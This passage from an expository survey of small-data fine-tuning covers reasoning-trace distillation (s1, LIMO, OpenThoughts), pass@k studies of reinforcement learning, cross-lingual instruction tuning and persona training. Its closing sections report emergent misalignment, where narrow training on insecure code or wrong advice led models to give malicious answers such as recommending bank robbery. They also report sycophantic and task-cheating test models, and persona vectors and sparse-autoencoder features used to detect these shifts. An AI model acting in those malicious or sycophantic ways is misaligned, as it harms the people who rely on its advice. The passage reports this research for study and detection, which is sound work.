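Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly math, and had a Google Gemini reasoning model write a trace and an answer for each. After removing failed and badly formatted examples, they kept 384 from datasets they trusted. From the rest, they dropped any question that either of two Qwen models could solve. They then filled the remaining places in the training set by repeatedly picking a subject at random and then a question within it, favoring long traces.

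They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the assistant version of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model, for 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. This raised the number of AIME problems it solved from 8 to 15 out of 30. The researchers raised this to 17 without further training by using *budget forcing*, which means blocking the end marker when the model is about to finish its working and adding the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", and after the "Wait" it reread the word and found three.

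Muennighoff and colleagues also trained the same model on other selections from their pool. MATH500 has 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 chosen only for variety | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
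| The selected 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

The 1,000 random examples are about as good as the full pool, so comparing the two is the fairest test of the effect of quantity. The model trained on the full pool solved five more AIME problems and scored six points higher on GPQA. More data of the same quality seems to have helped, although training took about 56 times as much computing. Training on 1,000 carefully selected examples gave nearly the same result as the full pool.

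Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that the full pool offers no substantial gain over their selection. The AIME evidence is weak because, with 30 problems, their 95% confidence interval runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better. The MATH500 interval is only about two and a half points either way, but scores above 90% leave little room for improvement.

An automated grader judged only 53.6% of the selected traces to be correct. The researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted to capture the reasoning process. The model still improved, which is good evidence that it was learning how to reason rather than a set of answers. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), a project that builds public reasoning datasets, tested this more directly. When its researchers used a GPT model to check math answers and discarded the failures, the trained model averaged 40.0 on their benchmarks,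 compared with 41.6 when they discarded examples at random.

### LIMO: 817 solutions and a stronger claim

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) started with tens of millions of math problems. It removed those that a small math model could solve in a few attempts, then those that much stronger models, including DeepSeek R1, solved too often. After balancing the mix of subjects, it had 817 problems. The candidate solutions came from people and several models, including R1. From those with correct answers, it chose the ones that were clearly organized, explained the difficult steps and included frequent checks.

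Ye and colleagues used the same starting model as s1. Its score rose from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME 2024, from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH500 and from 48.0% to 66.7% on GPQA. The starting AIME score is lower than in s1 partly because Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues used one. The project's repository, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), later added a score of 44.6% on AIME 2025. That exam took place after the model was trained, so the problems can't have been in the training data.

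Ye and colleagues argue that a small number of good demonstrations can bring out complex reasoning if the model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining and has room to write out long working. Their best evidence that pretraining knowledge matters comes from Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size with less math in its pretraining. After training on the same 817 examples, it scored only 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH500.

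They also trained on three sets of 500 problems with solutions by R1. Training on past AIME problems gave 51.5% on AIME 2024, about 16 points more than training on easy problems, perhaps partly because past AIME problems resemble the test. But even the easy set must have raised the score to about 35%, roughly double the starting model's. Easy problems are very unlikely to have taught the model the mathematics it needed for AIME. R1's solutions more likely taught it to work at greater length and check its steps.

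The kind of solution mattered more than the number. When Ye and colleagues trained the starting model on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions from a public collection, its AIME score fell to 6.5%. The score was 50.2% when the model was trained on 114,000 R1 traces from an early OpenThoughts dataset, still below LIMO's.

*LIMI* (2025) extends the idea to agents, models that carry out tasks by using tools and writing code. It reports that a model trained on 78 examples scored an average of 57.2% on such tasks. Versions of GLM-4.5 trained on other datasets scored 40.9% with 10,000 examples, 33.7% with 7,610 and 39.2% with 260. The comparison shows that the 78 examples were better suited to the tests, but because the datasets differ in content as well as size, more examples of the same kind might still have helped.

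### What the example counts leave out

Both s1 and LIMO started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions, and trained it on 1,000 and 817 examples respectively. Even a model that its developer calls "base" may have seen instruction and reasoning data in pretraining. The experiments therefore show how few examples it takes to turn a capable assistant into a reasoning model, which is a smaller step than the one Zhou and colleagues took with LIMA.

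The traces also came from stronger models. Gemini, which wrote all the traces for s1, scored 60.0% on AIME 2024, and s1 scored 56.7% with budget forcing. Muennighoff and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning on millions of samples. A thousand traces were enough to teach a model a way of reasoning that had taken much more training to develop.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which covers the s1 experiment, describes the result as "revealing that reasoning capability is latent in pretrained weights". That goes further than the evidence. The Qwen1.5 comparison makes it very likely that the starting model must supply most of the mathematics. But a model that copies a stronger one may also learn strategies it would never have used otherwise, and an accuracy score can't show whether a strategy was newly learned or already latent.

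### Larger sets of traces

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset. When they used the same recipe to build datasets of 316 to 31,600 examples, average scores rose strongly with size, most clearly in math and code. They then scaled the dataset up to 1.2 million examples. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter models from four generations of this work.

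| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% |

Dataset size doesn't explain all of the rise, because the recipe also improved between generations. In the last step, the researchers added only 20% more data but changed both the questions and the model that wrote the answers. Still, OpenThinker3-7B did better on both exams than LIMO, which has more than four times as many parameters. Guha and colleagues also report that the same 7B model did better when trained on their data than on the LIMO examples or an updated version of the s1 examples.

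Much of the extra data consisted of new solutions to questions already in the dataset. The final dataset has 16 answers per question, so its 1.2 million examples cover at most about 75,000 questions. Since more solutions to the same question add few new facts, the benefit probably comes from practice at applying existing knowledge. This is compatible with the claim that models learn almost all their knowledge in pretraining, but not with the claim that a thousand examples are enough.

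*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) sorts the AIME 2024 problems into four levels of difficulty, which helps explain how both sets of results can be right. To go from solving the easy problems to solving over 90% of the medium ones, a model mainly had to adopt R1's style of reasoning and write at length, which small datasets such as LIMO's can teach. The style wasn't enough for the hard problems, where larger training sets still helped. Each level contains only a few of the 30 problems, but the pattern fits the scores above. Muennighoff and colleagues list a score of 72.6% on AIME 2024 for a model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples, and they call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could match that.

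### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Researchers have had a similar dispute about reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and a program rewards correct answers. This training clearly raises scores. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether the trained model can solve any problem that the original model couldn't solve given enough attempts.

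Their measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, then for that problem:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Its average pass@1 is 6%. With 256 attempts, its chance of solving B at least once is 1 − 0.98^256, or 99.4%, and it is almost certain to solve A. Now suppose that reinforcement learning raises A to 90% but reduces B to zero. The average pass@1 rises to 45%, but the average pass@256 falls to 50%. The base model overtakes the trained one at 14 attempts.

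Yue and colleagues found this pattern in math, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the math test Minerva, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but reduced the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

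Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. A program that guessed AIME answers at random would have a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. So the researchers read the working on the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model produced sound working in at least one attempt on 24 of 25 GSM8K problems and on 5 of 6 clear cases from AIME 2024. The AIME sample is small, but programming tests, which are much harder to pass by luck, gave similar results.

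If these findings hold generally, reinforcement learning fits the knowledge claim well, because it makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. It is still very useful, because someone who doesn't know the answer can't pick out the one correct attempt in 256. They benefit far more from a model that succeeds 90% of the time than from one that succeeds 10%.

Yue and colleagues found a different effect from training on a stronger model's traces. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output solved many more problems than the original, however many attempts each was allowed. They conclude that traces can teach new patterns of reasoning. This complicates the usual view that s1 and LIMO only elicited abilities their base models already had, since both used the same kind of training. But DeepSeek used far more examples, so the comparison doesn't show that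 a thousand traces would have this effect.

Later results on reinforcement learning are mixed. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found the same crossing on AIME with a 7B model, but its trained 32B model stayed ahead of the base model throughout. On zebra puzzles, logic problems that are probably rarer in pretraining data than math or code, training widened the range of problems each model could solve. The paper also warns that pass@k depends heavily on the sampling settings. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims, contrary to Yue and colleagues, that reinforcement learning can take a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model when the training problems follow a planned order, or curriculum.

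The zebra puzzles are the most informative of these cases. They suggest that Yue and colleagues' result depends on how much relevant material the model saw in pretraining, and that later training can add more where pretraining covered less.

### The 2026 survey

In their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) conclude that the structure and quality of reasoning data matter more than the amount. They cite s1 and LIMO as evidence that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough, and another study in which ten were enough in an extreme setting. They add that more data sometimes hurts.

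This conclusion is too favorable to small datasets. The survey's discussion of quantity doesn't mention OpenThoughts, and its example of more data reducing performance comes from models that work with images as well as text. Whether a dataset is "sufficient" also depends on the level of performance wanted. About a thousand traces can produce a large first improvement in a strong model, but the best scores among comparable open models have come from hundreds of thousands of examples or more.

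In their survey, Yu and colleagues treat what the traces teach as an open question. In the ten-example study, reasoning still improved substantially when the content of the examples was corrupted, which suggests that the model was copying a format. But other studies found that fine-tuning increases the number of problems a model can solve when given many attempts. They also warn that many findings in this area are correlational. Longer traces, for example, often come with harder problems or a different teacher. Undertraining is a risk here too, since several studies in the survey found that reasoning data needs multiple passes to work well.

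## Instruction following across languages from mostly English examples

If tuning only teaches a base model which format to answer in, the language of the examples shouldn't matter much. A model that read plenty of Spanish in pretraining should be able to learn from English examples how to answer helpfully in Spanish. If it also needs thousands of Spanish examples, tuning is teaching it more than the superficial alignment hypothesis claims.

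To be useful in Spanish, a model has to follow the request, reply in Spanish and produce the relevant facts when prompted in Spanish. English examples might bring out one of these abilities without the others, and a single helpfulness score combines all three.

### Tuning in one language and testing in twelve

In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tested the prediction on PaLM 2-S, which Google had pretrained on hundreds of languages. They took 1,000 English examples from LIMA and 3,640 from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by crowd workers. They machine-translated all 4,640 into 11 other languages, including Spanish, Chinese, Estonian and Swahili, and tuned a separate model on each of the 12 languages.

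A larger PaLM 2 model compared each model's responses to 617 instructions in each language with those of the model tuned entirely in that language. A tie counted as half a win, so a score of 50 means the two were equally good. The English-tuned model had the highest average. The Hindi-tuned model had the lowest, but it scored over 30 in 9 of the other 11 languages. The researchers checked 240 responses to prompts in languages the models had not been tuned on, and 239 were in the language of the prompt.

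They then replaced 1% of the English examples, about 40, with examples spread over the other 11 languages. These examples, fewer than four per language, clearly improved the responses in those languages. When they took the non-English examples from only five languages, scores also rose in six languages that had no examples. A model tuned on a set split evenly among the 12 languages matched or beat the single-language models in 8 of them, with a twelfth as many examples per language. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, had similarly found that tuning one model on several languages worked at least as well as tuning one per language with the same amount of computation.

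Four examples can't teach a model Estonian, so its Estonian must have come from pretraining. This is good evidence for the knowledge claim. It supports the small-data claim only for adding a language, because the model was also tuned on about 4,600 English examples.

### How many languages a mostly English model needs

PaLM 2 had unusually broad pretraining, but in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023) studied four models whose pretraining text was mostly English: Llama 2 7B and 70B, Llama 3 8B and Falcon 7B. They started with 3,200 English examples from OpenAssistant and replaced 200 at a time with examples in another language, up to five languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the helpfulness of responses to 300 prompts on a scale of 1 to 6.

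Adding a second language to the English training set greatly improved Llama 2 7B in most languages, and its scores leveled off at three languages. Languages absent from the training set gained about as much as those in it. Translations of the English examples worked as well as original ones, so the benefit came from the added languages rather than from new kinds of request. The 70B model mostly leveled off at two languages.

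Kew and colleagues automatically gave the lowest grade to any response in the wrong language. Some or perhaps most of the improvement may therefore come from replying in the right language rather than from better content. This would fit their finding that adding languages barely changed accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where the language of the reply hardly matters. Kew and colleagues suggest that a few multilingual examples teach the model to match the user's language, and present this as a refinement of the superficial alignment hypothesis.

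Tuning on two or three languages isn't always enough. *How Many Languages Make Good Multilingual Instruction Tuning?* (Ji and Chen, 2024) tuned BLOOM, an open multilingual model, on 1 to 52 languages. Adding languages helped, and accuracy often rose significantly when the training set included the test language. In *No Optimal Language Set Exists for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (2024), however, BLOOM-7B did best with 13 or 14 languages and got worse with more.

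### Language confusion

*Language confusion* is the fault of answering, wholly or partly, in a language the user didn't want. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, built a test for it in 15 languages with these measures:

line-level pass rate = responses with every line in the right language / all responses

word-level pass rate = responses with no stray foreign words / responses that pass the line test

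Suppose a model answers 100 Korean prompts. In 80 responses every line is in Korean, but 4 of those contain a stray English word. The line-level pass rate is 80%, and the word-level pass rate is 76/80, or 95%. The researchers combine the two with a harmonic mean, 2 × 80 × 95 / (80 + 95) = 86.9%. If only one of the 100 responses is in Korean and it has no stray words, the word-level rate is 100% but the combined score is just 2%.

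Marchisio and colleagues compared base models with their released assistant versions on prompts in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese.

| Model | Line-level pass rate, base | Line-level pass rate, assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7% | 12.1% |
| Command R | 85.9% | 99.6% |
| Command R+ | 78.4% | 99.2% |

The Llama assistants usually answered in English. Their developer had probably tuned them mainly on English examples, and they seem to have learned to answer in English as part of the format. A base model can have a high pass rate without answering the question. Command R's base model, for example, often translated the prompt instead.

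A controlled experiment with that base model supports this explanation. Across the full set of languages, the base model passed the line test 86.2% of the time. Tuning it on English examples alone reduced this to 77.8%, while tuning it on a set with 10% non-English data raised it to 98.3%. Without tuning, putting five worked examples in the prompt, in languages other than the one being tested, raised it to 99.0%. The base model could already stay in one language, and a few examples were enough to make it do so more reliably.

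*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) found a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B, a newer multilingual model. Where the model risked switching to another language, its three most probable next tokens included one in the right language 99.29% of the time, but a token in another language often had a higher probability.

### Helpfulness transfers better than factual accuracy

A model tuned only on English examples won't necessarily answer in English when prompted in another language. In *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024) tuned Llama 2 13B, whose pretraining data was only about 2% non-English, on Dolly's 15,000 English examples. They also tuned it on LIMA's 1,000. For each language, fluent speakers rated responses to 30 prompts from 0 to 2 on several qualities. The "other" columns average French, Portuguese and Russian.

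| Quality | Dolly, English | Dolly, other | LIMA, English | LIMA, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.77 | 1.35 | 1.60 | 0.94 |
| Right language | 2.00 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 1.27 |
| Fluency | 2.00 | 1.81 | 1.97 | 1.25 |
| Factual accuracy | 1.80 | 1.46 | 1.83 | 1.16 |

After tuning on Dolly, the model usually replied in the right language and was fairly helpful, but this depended on the learning rate. A rate ten times higher made it overfit to English and mix languages, while a rate ten times lower left it undertrained, and it gave more irrelevant answers in some languages.

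LIMA's examples worked nearly as well as Dolly's in English but much worse in the other languages, whatever the learning rate. A small sample of Dolly gave similar results, so the cause was the size of the set rather than something peculiar to LIMA. This limits the small-data claim for a mostly English model. But Chirkova and Nikoulina trained every model for the same number of steps, so the models repeated the small sets more times. Stopping earlier might have reduced the overfitting to English.

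Language confusion can't explain the lower factual accuracy outside English, because the raters scored accuracy only on responses in the right language. For example, the model could explain in English the rules of sports popular in the United States, but often made them up in other languages. Adding translated examples in French, Portuguese and Russian raised the language score from 1.87 to 1.96, but accuracy fell from 1.46 to 1.24.

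Pretraining is the likely reason, because a model that learns a fact in one language can't always recall it in another. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) describes a model that correctly identified Rashed Al Shashai as being from Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but not in English or Swahili. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested this more directly by training a model further on data with no Persian text about certain subjects, then asking about them in Persian. The model's transfer score for facts learned in English was 39.9%, and its overall accuracy was so low that the paper calls the transfer limited at most.

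These results fit the view that tuning adds few facts. They also suggest that whether a base model knows something can depend on the language of the question.

### Newer multilingual models

Later experiments mostly confirm that a little multilingual data helps a lot in conversation, but some other tasks need more. Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025), in *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, tuned two sizes of Aya 23, a multilingual model from Cohere, on 10,000 English examples plus up to 5,000 in each of four other languages. With the smaller model, instruction following stopped improving after about 400 examples per added language, while math needed roughly 13 times as many. The 35-billion-parameter model did almost as well with English examples alone. The hypothesis predicts this result if a larger model has learned more about each language in pretraining.

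In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) ran 220 experiments on Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 base models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on school math and on writing correctly formatted calls to software tools, with thousands of examples per language. Adding a second language to the English examples improved results in other languages about 74% of the time, with median gains of 1.6 points in math and 3.4 in tool calls. When the added language was the one being tested, the median gains were 8.4 and 9.3 points. English-only tuning therefore taught much of each task but usually left room for improvement. Some of the gains may come from additional training, since the added translations doubled the size of the training sets.

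Gains from training on English reasoning transfer well to other languages. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested a 14-billion-parameter version of s1, the model that Muennighoff and colleagues trained on 1,000 English reasoning traces. On 250 school math problems, accuracy rose from 82.0% to 92.4% in English and from an average of 69.8% to 79.9% in ten other languages. The gains were almost equal, but the starting model, Qwen2.5-Instruct, was already a multilingual assistant.

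The model reasoned mostly in English even when the question was in another language, quoting phrases from the question. *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer* (Bajpai, 2025) also found that two models trained on DeepSeek R1's output often switched to English partway through their reasoning. Training on English reasoning traces can therefore improve a model's answers in other languages without teaching it to reason in those languages.

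Language confusion has become less common in some released models. Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, passed the line test on 99.0% of ordinary prompts, but on only 81.4% of English prompts that asked for a reply in another language. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) still calls language confusion a fundamental obstacle to evaluating models across languages.

### High-resource and low-resource languages

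There is strong evidence that models tuned on mostly English examples can learn to follow requests in other high-resource languages, which have plenty of text in the pretraining data. They can also learn to reply in the user's language, most reliably when a few of the examples are not in English. Factual knowledge transfers between languages less well than these skills do.

The evidence is much weaker for low-resource languages, which have little pretraining text. Kew and colleagues' tuned Llama 2 7B produced mostly nonsense in Greek, Hindi and Icelandic. An automatic detector still recognized the text as the right language, so the detector's pass rate doesn't reflect this failure. Adding more languages to the tuning data helped little, presumably because the model had never learned these languages well enough.

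Even stronger models benefit from direct examples in low-resource languages. Dhaliwal and colleagues compared models trained on nine languages that didn't include the test language with models trained on English and the test language. For high-resource languages other than English, the nine-language models always did at least as well. For low-resource languages, they matched the models trained on English and the test language in only 62.5% of cases and never beat them.

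A very large English dataset may also weaken a model in other languages. The s1 model scored 57.2% on the math problems in Swahili, up from 40.4% before tuning. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 English and Chinese examples scored only 22.4%, and *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* suggests that it had lost some of its ability in lower-resource languages.

Smaller additions of English data can also have mixed effects. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), English task data raised a model's math accuracy in Tamil from 55.7% to 84.3% without any Tamil math examples. But English data for a retrieval task lowered the model's Tamil accuracy on that task from 93.7% to 67.0%. Its English retrieval score changed by less than three points, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the drop in Tamil.

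## Giving a model a persona with a small fine-tuning set

A few examples can influence both the language a model replies in and its *persona*, the consistent character, identity or manner it adopts across conversations. Some developers only want a model to state its own name and maker, while others want it to play a character with a life story or keep the same manner and values on every subject. Names and biographies are facts, so teaching them tests the knowledge claim, while teaching a manner tests the style claim. The results for manner are more surprising, because small, narrow datasets have changed how models behave on subjects that the examples never mention.

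### A name and a maker

A base model's pretraining can't teach it the name a later developer will choose. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built its Tülu 3 assistants from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists 24 "hardcoded" prompts with answers the developers wrote by hand. They repeated each prompt ten times, for a total of only 240 of the 939,344 fine-tuning examples. They also removed responses that contained information about models or their developers, which could have taught Tülu the wrong name.

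*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) counted about 220 examples in this data that teach the model who it is. They had an effect Ai2 didn't intend, which is that Tülu 3 sometimes claims Ai2 made other companies' models too. One of these is Claude, which Anthropic announced nine months before Llama 3.1's knowledge cutoff, so the base model's training data probably included who made it. The examples seem to have taught the model a loose link between questions about an AI's maker and the answer "Ai2". Fine-tuning therefore taught Tülu 3 who made it, which pretraining couldn't have done, but it also sometimes overrode what the model had probably learned in pretraining about who made Claude.

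About 250 other examples in Tülu 3's training data had a similar effect. They correct questions with false premises, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model learned to reject true premises in questions of the same form. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues retrained models to check the cause, and found that the problem shrank when they removed some of the corrections or added examples that accept true claims.

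### A character with a biography

*Character-LLM* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained a separate copy of LLaMA 7B, a base model, to play each of nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Voldemort. GPT-3.5 turned a profile of each character, usually a Wikipedia page, into 1,400 to 2,200 scripted scenes with dialogue and the character's private thoughts. Each character's training set has a similar number of examples to LIMA, but the sets average 754,000 words, more than the whole LIMA dataset.

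The researchers then interviewed the models with about 1,300 questions in total, and GPT-3.5 rated the answers. For comparison, they gave Alpaca 7B, Vicuna 7B and ChatGPT a paragraph describing each character. The trained models scored higher than Alpaca and Vicuna on personality, memory, staying in character and avoiding knowledge the character wouldn't have. Overall they did about as well as ChatGPT, but were weak at expressing the character's values. Shao and colleagues suspect the trained models' shorter answers lowered their scores there.

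These scores are weak evidence that the biographies were accurate. When asked about his parents, the model trained to play Beethoven described a father who beat him for mistakes and a mother who worked as a seamstress in Vienna. Shao and colleagues praise the answer for its memories and emotion, but Beethoven's mother died in Bonn five years before he settled in Vienna. GPT-3.5 assigned the scores, and it had also invented details to fill out the scenes.

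The researchers added fewer than 100 "protective" scenes per character, in which someone asks about things the character couldn't know. The Beethoven model trained without these scenes answered a request to write a sorting program in Python, while the one trained with them said it didn't understand the question. So few scenes probably taught the model when not to use its programming ability rather than erasing it, which fits the style claim well.

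### A manner that holds under pressure

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained models to maintain a particular manner without giving them a biography. They used 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones, and three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). All three models were already assistants, so the experiments show how to change an existing persona rather than create one from a base model.

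For each persona, the researchers wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, followed the constitution while answering LIMA's prompts and some new ones. The model being trained answered the same prompts in its usual way. The researchers then trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the other. The in-character response was always the preferred one.

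In the next stage, the partly trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on all 12,000. In one reflection, a Llama model with a nonchalant persona wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Although people wrote only a page or so of instructions for each persona, the resulting dataset was not small.

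Maiya and colleagues tested whether models would keep their personas when 500 prompts included instructions to stop role-playing and answer as their real selves. They checked whether a classifier trained to recognize the 11 personas could still identify the right one. Models that got their persona only from a prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. *Activation steering*, which adds a fixed direction to a model's internal activity as it writes, worked much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The trained models had the highest average scores.

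The researchers also let the original assistant answer first, then prompted the trained model with "tell me more". The middle columns below give the classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications and has a maximum of 1. The last two columns show how often a judge found the fully trained model's answers more coherent.

| Model | In character after DPO only | In character after both stages | More coherent than prompting | More coherent than steering |
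|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 89% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 93% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 57% | 82% |

The coherence figures may be too favorable, because the judge was GLM 4.5 Air, whose answers the models had learned to imitate. Gemma's 57% against prompting could also be due to chance. The classifier results don't have the same problem, but they cover only direct instructions and a single follow-up.

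In another test, the researchers asked models to pick one of two traits and answer in that manner without naming it. The researchers then used 25,000 answers to rank about 150 traits for each model. The average correlation between the three models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. Traits that the constitution never mentions also fell in the rankings if they conflicted with it, so the models had learned more than a list of phrases.

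Maiya and colleagues report that the personas had little effect on general ability, except for the malicious one. Llama's MMLU score fell from 67.4% to 65.3% with the loving persona and to 53.9% with the malicious one. The malicious persona's constitution encourages misleading answers, so the larger drop may reflect deliberate errors rather than lost knowledge. However, the loving persona also lowered Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by about seven points.

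### How narrow examples change the whole persona

The examples in Open Character Training cover many subjects, so it's not surprising that the persona appears everywhere. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that much narrower data could also have a broad effect. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 Python requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*.

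Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. The researchers fine-tuned models on each set and tested them on 44 unrelated prompts, counting an answer as misaligned only if it was malicious, illegal or unethical. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment and the matching correct answers did not, so the misalignment came from the wrong answers rather than from fine-tuning on a narrow subject.

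Wang and colleagues think the model learned many characters in pretraining, including villains. Villains often give bad advice, so making a villain more active lowers the loss when the training data is bad advice, but the model also picks up the villain's other habits.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows why a narrow fault might lead to a broad change. Suppose a model starts out 97% likely to write as a helpful expert, nearly 3% as a general villain, and 0.01% as someone who is malicious only about cars. The expert gives bad car advice 1% of the time, and the other two give it 60% of the time. After three bad answers about cars, the villain's probability under Bayes' rule is above 99%. The car-only character remains about 300 times less likely than the villain, as it was at the start, because both are equally likely to give those answers. Good advice on other subjects would shift the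 odds toward the car-only character. Training adjusts weights instead of applying Bayes' rule, so this is only an analogy.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite a supporting result in which models reached a general form of misalignment more easily than a narrow one. They also describe emergent misalignment as related to "weird generalization", the wider spread of other narrow behavior in tuning data, which Betley and colleagues reported in December 2025.

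A dataset can misalign a model even when only some of its examples are bad. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, while for code it took 75%.

### Persona vectors and predicting the spread

Waiting for bad answers is a slow way to discover that a model's persona has changed. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025 as a way to measure a trait inside the model. As Lambert explains, the vector is a difference between two averages:

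persona vector = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

An activation is the list of numbers that represents the text at some point inside the model. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but suppose they have two. If the average is (4, 3) when the model flatters the user and (1, −1) when it doesn't, the vector is the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5. To measure flattery in other activations, researchers project them onto the vector by multiplying matching numbers, adding the results and dividing by 5. The flattering average scores 4.8 and the other scores −0.2. If a model's average activation moves from (1, 0) to (2, 2) during tuning, its score rises from 0.6 to 2.8. The developer could take that rise as a sign that the model is becoming more flattering, perhaps before anyone notices it in the answers. Subtracting the vector while the model writes can suppress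 the trait.

Wang and colleagues found an early warning of this kind with a sparse autoencoder, which finds directions without researchers having to choose a trait first. They called one of its features the "toxic persona" because it responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. The feature's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the code or health answers in the fine-tuning set were bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment.

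Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, predicted the spread from behavior alone. They tuned five assistants to be unsafe or sycophantic on one subject and measured how often the trait appeared on others. One of their sources was a public collection of harmful medical advice, which has 7,049 examples according to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026). The two rates followed roughly the same line for all five models:

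Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. With made-up values of α = −0.8 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice on the other subject 21% of the time. At a medical rate of 90%, the other rate would be 49%.

Changing common training settings mostly moved models along the line, so gentler training reduced the spread only by teaching less of the original behavior. Tuning only the last three layers did change the slope. From medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, β was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. A model can therefore learn an unsafe habit with less spread than ordinary tuning produces. The line predicts unsafe behavior in new models only roughly, with a median R² of 0.67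 for models left out of the fit.

Sycophancy spread to other subjects at about the same rate as on the training subject, whichever layers the researchers tuned. Very little data may be needed to produce it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used only about 20 examples to train its sycophantic test models, compared with about 1,000 for the models that learned to cheat on tasks.

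### The default assistant

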